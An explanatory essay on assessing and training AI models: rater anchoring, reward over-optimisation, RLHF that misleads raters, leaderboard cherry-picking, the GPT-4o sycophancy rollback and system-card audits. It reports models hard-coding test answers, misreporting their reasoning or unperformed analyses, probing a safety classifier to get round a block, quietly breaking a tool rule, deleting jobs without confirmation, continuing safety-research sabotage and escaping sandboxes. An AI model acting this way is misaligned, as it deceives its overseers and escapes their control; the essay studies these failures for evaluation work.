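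Schroeder and colleagues measured an effect of about this size. On an accuracy score from 0 to 1, GPT-4 got 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Agreement between raters rises as well, because they have all seen the same suggestion, so a developer may mistake anchoring for reliability. (A contractor who secretly consults a chatbot can distort the figures in the same way.)

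The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. Several labels can reasonably fit one quotation, the suggestions may have drawn raters' attention to some they had overlooked, and raters failed simple comprehension checks about as often with help as without it. But even if the suggestions improved the labels, they are no longer an independent test of GPT-4.

Anchoring can clearly do harm when there is a right answer. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the fact-checking model's reasoning and verdicts as well as its evidence, accuracy rose to 86 per cent on sentences the model had got right, but raters did significantly worse than people without help on sentences it had got wrong. Showing raters two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts removed both the harm and the benefit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who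 are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant.

### Rating first, and sharing out the cases

One way to reduce people's reliance on a model's suggestion is to have them rate the work before seeing the suggestion and again afterwards. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make an initial decision. Even if the second rating is used for training, the developer can use the first to test the assisting model, because it was made without the model's help.

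However, people can still be persuaded out of a correct answer after committing to it. Rahman and colleagues' judges all recorded an answer first. When a judge started out right and the single adviser then argued for the wrong side, the judge ended up wrong about half the time.

Another remedy is to give people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the model. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the most common verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. They kept the model's verdict when confidence was above 62 per cent and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The table shows the effect of using different verdicts for those 280. Its counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

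| Source of the verdict on uncertain sentences | Correct out of 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 169 | 87.7% |
| Majority of unaided raters | 200 | 89.3% |
| Majority of raters who saw search results and quotations | 237 | 91.3% |

People who rated every sentence without help reached 80.6 per cent by majority vote, so the combination beat both people alone and the model alone. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

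This method depends on the model's confidence being low when it is wrong. By the same arithmetic, about 125 of the roughly 167 remaining errors were among the sentences that no person saw. People would still need to check a sample of those sentences, as they would with a panel's unanimous verdicts.

People's confidence can also help to identify which of their judgements are more likely to be correct. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61.3 per cent of all judgements made after a debate were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6 per cent of judgements were that confident, so a developer would need another way to settle the rest.

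### Comparing the team with its members

Assistance can make people's ratings more accurate but still less accurate than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time, so anyone who accepted all its answers would score 75 per cent. If assistance raised people's scores from 55 to 70 per cent, it would look successful unless those scores were compared with the 75 per cent baseline.

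Such results are common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than either member alone when the people were better than the AI on their own, which fits the results for the 280 uncertain sentences.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study with more optimistic results, in which people who talked to a model did better than both unaided people and the model alone. They concluded that participants probably did well partly because they knew some answers that the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

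Besides total accuracy, it matters whether raters catch the model's errors, and a rater who accepts every answer will catch none. In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. A developer comparing methods therefore needs to report results separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong.

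The comparison can also change as raters gain experience. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Quotations no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the model's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. Sending those sentences to unaided raters still worked, and gave an overall accuracy of 90.3 per cent.

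## What happens when a model is trained hard on an imperfect assessment?

An assessment that is right nine times in ten may be good enough to compare two finished models but unsafe to train on, because training reinforces the highest-scoring responses, and these include ones that exploit the assessment's mistakes. Researchers often cite Goodhart's law here: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

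Studying over-optimisation with human raters is expensive because people would have to judge new responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters.

### The rise and fall of true quality

The large "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. Its score counted as the true quality of a response. The experiment had three steps:

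1. The gold model compared pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher, until the researchers had 100,000 comparisons.
2. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They optimised an assistant against a small model's score, and tracked how the gold model scored the same responses.

True quality first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, in which the small model picks the best of n responses, this curve fitted well:

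true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which the KL penalty uses to measure drift. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the small model's mistakes reduce the gain. In best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each equal increase in d takes far more samples than the last.

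The table assumes that a is 1, b is 0.25 and the measured score equals d. The last assumption is a simplification, though Gao and colleagues found that the measured score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

| d | Responses to choose from | Measured score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

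Quality peaks at d = 2. At d = 4, the chosen responses are no better than the starting model's average response, but the measured score is twice what it was at d = 2. A developer who saw only the measured score would have no reason to stop.

The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a different curve, d(a − b log d), which doesn't hold near the starting point. Reinforcement learning drifted much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so an amount of drift that is harmless with reinforcement learning may be excessive with best-of-n.

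Part of the explanation is luck. A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model happened to overrate it, and picking the top scorer selects for both. If true quality and random error follow bell curves of equal width, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. Errors of this kind would slow the improvement but couldn't make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues infer that the errors follow a different pattern or that something else is also at work. One likely cause is that the assistant starts producing kinds of response that the reward model consistently misjudges.

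Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data helped, but going over the same data four times didn't. Larger assistants gained less from optimisation because they started better, but their quality peaked at almost the same amount of drift from the starting model.

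The gold model always gives the same answer the same score, and it has the same architecture as the models trained on its scores, so the curve for human raters could well have a different shape.

### What later work added

Direct preference optimisation also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall in this family of methods.

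Gao and colleagues couldn't describe neatly how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows (d squared, in the earlier notation). If K is well below log M, the developer is wasting data. If it is well above, the extra optimisation gains nothing and may do harm.

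Tests of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. This is a 500-fold increase, but the natural logarithm of the number only about doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6. By this formula, the developer could allow about twice as much divergence and expect a gain about 40 per cent larger.

The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than that for the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as the square root of log M, and slightly better when the labels contained realistic noise. Both fitted far better than a straight line. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people, and they reweighted or selected responses from a fixed assistant instead of training one. They leave human preferences and real training runs to future work.

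### When training fools the raters as well

In these experiments, the true judge stayed reliable and only the copy of it failed. Human judges may not stay reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write tests and run the code. The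 raters judged 250 questions per task, didn't know whether a response came from before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts.

For the passages, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another with one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest of its tests. This imitated the raters, who had written about two simple tests per program in a pilot.

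| | Passages, Arena reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often raters approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but raters approved their answers more often. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that row doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

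Training changed the kinds of errors the models made. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics, which a rater cited as the reason for agreeing with it. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so raters relied on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote. This can happen without a model intending to deceive, because training makes persuasive errors more common if they score better than clumsy ones.

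The raters spent slightly longer on programs after the model was trained (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, and the resulting models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

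The models were small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters, and the raters only judged answers right or wrong, under a tight time limit. More time or a critic like those in the previous section might have helped. But a developer can't assume that a method for catching planted deception will catch this kind. The researchers adapted a technique that had detected deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly by reading a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on the model they had trained.

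### Hacking tests and graders

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. For example, a model may write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem.

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives hacking rates for four models. The first test uses coding problems on which earlier models had often hacked. A model judge checks each solution for hacks, and hidden tests check whether it works on cases the tested model hadn't seen. The second test uses impossible tasks, on which the model can give up or cheat. Anthropic ran it once with minimal instructions and once with a prompt that told the model not to hard-code answers and to say if a task was unreasonable.

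| Model | Hack-prone problems, model judge | Hack-prone problems, hidden tests | Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | Impossible tasks, told not to hack | Sample of training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 7% | 80% | 45% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 53% | 20% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 3% | 30% | 23% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 55% | 35% | 1% |

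Opus 4.5 had a hacking rate of 0 per cent on the hack-prone problems and 55 per cent on the impossible tasks. The hack-prone problems came from Anthropic's own training tasks, so the zero rate may partly reflect how well training had dealt with those problems. The impossible tasks are artificial, but people do give assistants broken tests and requests that can't be met. Opus 4.5 still cheated on about a third of the impossible tasks when explicitly told not to.

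Models can also learn less obvious ways to get high marks from a grader. Opus 4.5 reached one answer in its reasoning but submitted another on roughly 1 per cent of its science and mathematics training questions. Anthropic thinks the model had most likely recognised the question and returned the known answer. In one transcript, a partly trained version repeatedly wrote that it meant to answer F, then gave E, the expected answer. In a few other cases, the model tried to submit several answers to the same question.

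Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports a similar pattern. Reviewers found a surprising number of training transcripts in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on internally. Analyses of the model's internal activity also detected cases where it was aware of a grader but did not say so. The behaviour can carry over into use. When a classifier wrongly blocked a code change by an early version of Opus 5 during internal use, the model ran the classifier on its own machine and split up the input until it found what had triggered the block, so that it could work around it. Anthropic found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored.

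In an August 2026 report, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, linked agents' misconduct in an evaluation to their interest in how the scorer worked.

### The best of 27 models

A developer can over-optimise for an assessment without training on it, by making many versions of a model and publishing whichever scores best. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of responses.

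*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this happening on Arena, the public voting site. Some developers privately tested several unreleased versions, and only the score of a version they later released became public. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on Arena's separate ranking for images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

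To see how much luck is involved, they entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them on the ranking. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. (Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the ranking.)

Arena replied, correctly, that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer exploits that noise by keeping the best of many scores. The margins were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would on average be about 20 points too high.

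Arena estimates a smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. It rejects the simulation by Singh and colleagues, in which the gain depended on how much they assumed the versions would vary. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, makes the same objection and adds that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The simulation does look unreliable, because Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage but about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

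New votes remove luck, because the winning version is scored again on fresh comparisons, but they don't remove the effect of a preference that Arena's voters share. If visitors tend to like confident, heavily formatted answers, the version that best suits them will keep winning however many more of them vote, whether or not it serves other users better. Singh and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that developers can tailor models in this way. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a model judges this test, so the result doesn't establish that human voters would respond the same way.

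The two sides also disagree about access. Arena says developers may test as many versions as it has capacity for, and that its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena did not address cherry-picking in its first public response. He thinks cherry-picking gives companies a strong incentive to game the ranking.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and to cap private testing at, for example, three versions at a time. Under its September 2025 policy, Arena (then called LMArena) allows several private versions and marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It still shares the scores of unreleased versions only with their developer, so readers of the ranking can't tell whether a model was the only version tested or the best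 of 27.

### Limiting the damage

The KL penalty is a common safeguard, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did no more than stopping early. At any given amount of drift, the penalty raised the measured score but not the true one, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. A developer still has to find out where to stop, and that requires an independent check of quality. In the earlier example, stopping at d = 1 and stopping at d = 3 both forgo a quarter of the possible true gain, but the measured score is three times as high at d = 3.

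Fresh ratings of the assistant's latest responses can supply that check and also correct the reward model where it has started to fail. Collecting them takes weeks of raters' time. Aouad and colleagues' formula doesn't establish how much they help, because it assumes the developer chose all the pairs in advance. Comparisons that target the flawed responses the reward model currently overrates may help far more than the same number collected at the start. However, they work only if raters can spot the flaws, and Wen and colleagues' raters often couldn't.

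Another approach is to train several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and trust a high score only if they agree. Suppose three reward models give an honest response 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75, and give a response that exploits the first model 2.0, 0.1 and 0.3. The exploit has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.75, but if the developer uses the lowest score, the honest response wins by 0.7 to 0.1. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similarly cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models that learned from the same ratings share the raters' biases, just as model judges on a panel share biases. An ensemble also takes several times as much compute to score each response.

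Developers can also look for hacks by reviewing what the model did in training. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Anthropic found the switched answers this way, along with false claims of success and claims to have used tools that had failed. For Opus 5, it screened 15 per cent of the reinforcement-learning transcripts. If that sample was random, it had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one example of a trick that appeared in only 20 transcripts overall. But the reviewing model must also detect the trick and mention it in its summary, which is less certain when the two models are closely related.

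When a developer can't remove every opportunity to hack, it can try to limit what the model learns from hacking. Since Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting for many of its coding tasks, which adds a line to the training prompt saying that hacks are acceptable in that exercise. This is meant to keep a model that learns to cheat on a coding test from becoming less trustworthy elsewhere. The method doesn't prevent the hacks themselves, so developers still need better tests.

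### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

A model's written reasoning often reveals a hack. Once, during internal use, Opus 5 had instructions not to fetch web pages with a particular command. In its reasoning, it mentioned the rule and argued that the rule couldn't really apply, then used the command anyway. It didn't tell the user it had broken the rule, so anyone who read only the answer would have missed it.

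Some developers let people and monitoring systems read a model's reasoning but don't use it to calculate the reward. They do this because a model penalised for signs of cheating in its reasoning could raise its score either by cheating less or by writing less about it. If the second is easier to learn, training will produce a model that cheats as before but leaves no trace in its reasoning. The measured rate of cheating would fall, and the developer would have lost its best means of detecting it.

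On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card clarifying that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought, meaning its written reasoning. Outsiders can't check this statement. It also describes an intention, and a mistake in the training software could still pass the reasoning to a grader.

There is some evidence that the reasoning is worth protecting. In one test, Anthropic told Opus 4.5 to carry out a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor that could read everything it wrote. The model usually revealed the side task in its reasoning. It succeeded undetected only 7.7 per cent of the time, but that was significantly more often than earlier models did.

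A developer that avoids training on a model's reasoning has to tolerate reasoning it would like to improve. Opus 5's reasoning was harder to read than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but a developer that rewarded legibility would be training on the text it wants to keep honest. Even without such training, rewards for the final answer can change the reasoning that leads to it. Anthropic also found Opus 5's unspoken awareness of graders only because it examined the model's internal activity as well as its words.

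## How do assessments decide whether a model is released?

In May 2025, OpenAI explained how it decided whether to release a model, because it had just withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests.

### OpenAI's review in 2025

Each candidate went through four kinds of assessment. OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning a bad enough result would stop the launch.

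| Assessment | What it involved | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Running the model on prepared sets of prompts about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Evidence to weigh |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking with the model to judge how it behaved in practice | Evidence to weigh |
| Safety evaluations | Checking mainly whether a malicious user could do direct harm, and how the model answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block the launch |
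| User trials | Giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their clicks, choices and usage with those of other users | Evidence to weigh |

For the most capable models, the safety evaluations also covered severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and included red teaming.

OpenAI was already testing for deception and invented facts, but it used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. A candidate model that misled honest users could therefore pass the tests that did block launches, as long as it handled dangerous requests well.

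### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them in a single model. The changes behind the April 2025 update, which included better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal.

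The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no release evaluation measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of the release process.

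The company therefore had to decide whether to launch the update when the numbers were favourable but a few experts were uneasy. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well.

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update.
- **Friday 25 April:** It finished, and spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback.
- **Sunday 27 April:** By now the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly.
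- **Monday 28 April:** It began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Friday 2 May:** It published its detailed account and called the launch "the wrong call".

As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

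Training had rewarded the model for winning users' approval, and OpenAI's user trials also measured approval, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Learning to please people would therefore improve the model's trial results, however many users took part, so the trials could miss the training mistakes they should have caught.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This would help if the owner of the houseplant business was still using ChatGPT and giving feedback when she lost money. It would help less with people who never discover the advice was bad.

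The experts seem to have been right about this update, but it's unclear whether OpenAI should have withheld it on their word alone. OpenAI didn't say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, and a company that withheld every model that felt slightly off might withhold most of them. But OpenAI could have treated the complaint as a reason to run another test. Comparing the old and new versions on a few hundred prompts like the one about the houseplants would probably have shown the change.

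OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to explain future updates, even small ones, and their known limitations.

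### What a review draws on in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, covers much more evidence about behaviour than OpenAI's 2025 account. Some of it comes from Anthropic staff and outside users who used early versions of the model for real work. Both groups complained of overconfident claims, sometimes based on data the model had made up. Staff also found its tone condescending, especially in earlier versions. Outside users said it sometimes did less than they had asked or didn't investigate a request properly.

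Opus 5 looked better in the prepared tests. In one, a colleague suggests a faulty command for an unfamiliar tool, and the model should read the documentation before running anything similar. Opus 5 earned almost full marks for avoiding overconfidence. In another, the evidence about a failed computing job is confusing, and the model should find out that a suspect machine is healthy and leave it alone. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion on every problem. But a model can be careful before running a command and still overstate its findings in a report. Anthropic published both the complaints and the test results, and plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

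Automatic monitoring of internal use can find behaviour that users don't notice. In one case, Opus 5 was answering a multiple-choice question about a company's finances and calculated 3,300, which wasn't among the options. It guessed that the expected answer was 3,600, gave that, and left out the detailed figures that would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic found that fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses were at least this misleading about how the model had reached its answer. At a rate just under that, 10 million responses would still include almost 1,000 such answers.

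The review of training transcripts covered earlier found similar behaviour. For example, Opus 5 guessed the answer to a visual puzzle about a folded cube, then described an analysis it had never carried out. In coding work, it also frequently added fixes, tests and files that nobody had asked for.

Outside testers also examine the candidate model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research. Opus 5 didn't sabotage the research when it started the work itself. In a harder test, AISI gave each model a transcript in which the model appeared to have already begun the sabotage, and counted how often it continued. The table shows AISI's results as Anthropic reproduces them.

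| Model | Carried on with the sabotage | Reasoning and output differed | Partly refused to help with safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 11.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 18.1% |

Opus 5's 0.1 per cent is 2 of 1,482 samples. If the samples were independent, the true rate in this test could plausibly be between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. This result is enough to distinguish Opus 5 from Mythos 5, but not to estimate precisely how rare the behaviour is. AISI also tested a pre-release version, covered only one kind of sabotage, and warned that models might behave differently in real use.

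Anthropic also asked a model, Mythos 5, whether the draft report on Opus 5 misrepresented or omitted anything important, and gave it access to many internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion about Opus 5's behaviour. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found two main shortfalls. The draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, whose claims it could pass on to users without checking. It also understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the text in response.

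This is a useful check because Mythos 5 could compare the draft with far more internal discussion than an outside reader will see. But it can't replace an independent review, because Anthropic chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what to change. The same model had continued sabotaging safety research in 13.6 per cent of AISI's samples. That is a reason to have people verify the review's conclusions, though it doesn't mean the review was dishonest.

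### An automated behavioural audit, step by step

The audit is the broadest single test in the Opus 5 assessment. Suppose a developer wants to include the houseplant plan.

1. Someone writes a short description of a scenario, such as "a user wants praise for a business plan that loses money on every sale". Anthropic has a list of about 1,600 scenarios, most of them written by hand.
2. An investigator model sets the scene. It can write the system prompt, play the user, and invent tools and their results. It can also connect the model under test to real tools on an isolated computer.
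3. The investigator converses with the model under test. If the model points out the £3 loss, the investigator can rewind and try again with an owner who has already resigned and badly wants encouragement. One session can contain dozens of conversations.
4. A model judge reads the session and scores it on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy.
5. The developer averages the scores and compares them with those of earlier models. Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions for each model, two for each scenario.
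6. People read a sample. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts for its whole assessment of Opus 5, and experts read hundreds.

The investigators were a Mythos model and a version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, presumably because an ordinary assistant might refuse to play a criminal. Some scenarios continued real work sessions, 163 of which Anthropic chose because they gave the model particularly good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work.

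Anthropic warns that the scores are hard to interpret except by comparing models. The judge scores nearly every session on every quality, even where a fault is unlikely to appear, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. As a result, a large improvement can change a model's average only slightly. Suppose the judge gives 1 for no sycophancy and 8 for serious sycophancy. A model that is seriously sycophantic in 200 of the 3,200 sessions and not at all in the rest averages 1.4. If a new version halves the number of sycophantic sessions, the average falls only to 1.2.

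Opus 5 scored better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most qualities. Anthropic charts the averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals and treats several small differences as noise. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 at obeying explicit constraints. In one session, the model was reminded that deleting data required the user's confirmation in the current turn, but it decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was sufficient and deleted 120 jobs.

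Mythos 5 judged all the sessions, including those that tested Mythos 5 itself. It gave Opus 5 better scores on most qualities, so it didn't simply favour itself. But a fault that no Claude model recognises would be missing from all the scores, so comparing the models wouldn't reveal it. Outside testers and human readers are therefore important, even though they examine only a small number of transcripts.

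The audit can also cover the complete product, including the safeguards around the model. When safety classifiers detect a risky request to Opus 5, they can pass it to the less capable Opus 4.8. In about 1,000 sessions with this arrangement, scores were slightly worse on several qualities because Opus 4.8 behaves less well. Anthropic still considers the arrangement safer because a weaker model can give less help to someone who means harm.

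Later tests have drawn more on situations where models had already caused trouble. For Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). In November, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks could not be completed without escaping it.

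| Model | Scenarios in which it used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of about 1,800 independent scenarios, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points either way. The gap between it and Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. Its improvement on Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to be chance, but it still went outside the sandbox in more than 50 scenarios.

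### What a clean result can show

Suppose instead that a model had passed every test. If it fails at a true rate p, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent runs is

(1 − p)^1000

This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10 million similar conversations |
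|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. If a model failed once in every 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test runs would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including a failure, while 10 million conversations would include about 1,000 failures.

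The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 situations where a web page contained hidden malicious instructions, with ten attempts in each. No attack succeeded when the company's strongest safeguards were on. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the highest plausible success rate would be about 0.23 per cent. But if the ten attempts in each situation succeed or fail together, there are only 129 independent results, and the limit rises to 2.3 per cent.

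It also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only 80 per cent of them, 1,000 clean runs provide as much evidence as about 800 runs with a perfect judge, and the limit rises from 0.3 to about 0.37 per cent.

A further assumption is that the test resembles real use. Developers deliberately choose difficult scenarios, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations may be much lower than in the test. It may also be higher, if users do something the scenarios left out or if the model behaves better because it recognises a test. (In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a model judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports.)

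OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update before release because no release evaluation measured it. Running the same evaluations more times would not have helped. The behaviour was common enough for experts to sense it in conversation and for OpenAI to recognise it within days of release.

### Who decides, and by what rule

The developer makes the final decision on release. Anthropic has disclosed which of its officers set the safety standard for Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenAI wrote only "we decided" in its account of the GPT-4o launch.

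A fixed threshold commits the developer in advance to a particular response. Anthropic's thresholds for catastrophic risk mostly concern capabilities, and a model that crosses one may need stronger safeguards but still be fit for release. For example, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with classifiers that block requests for such help, along with other protections.

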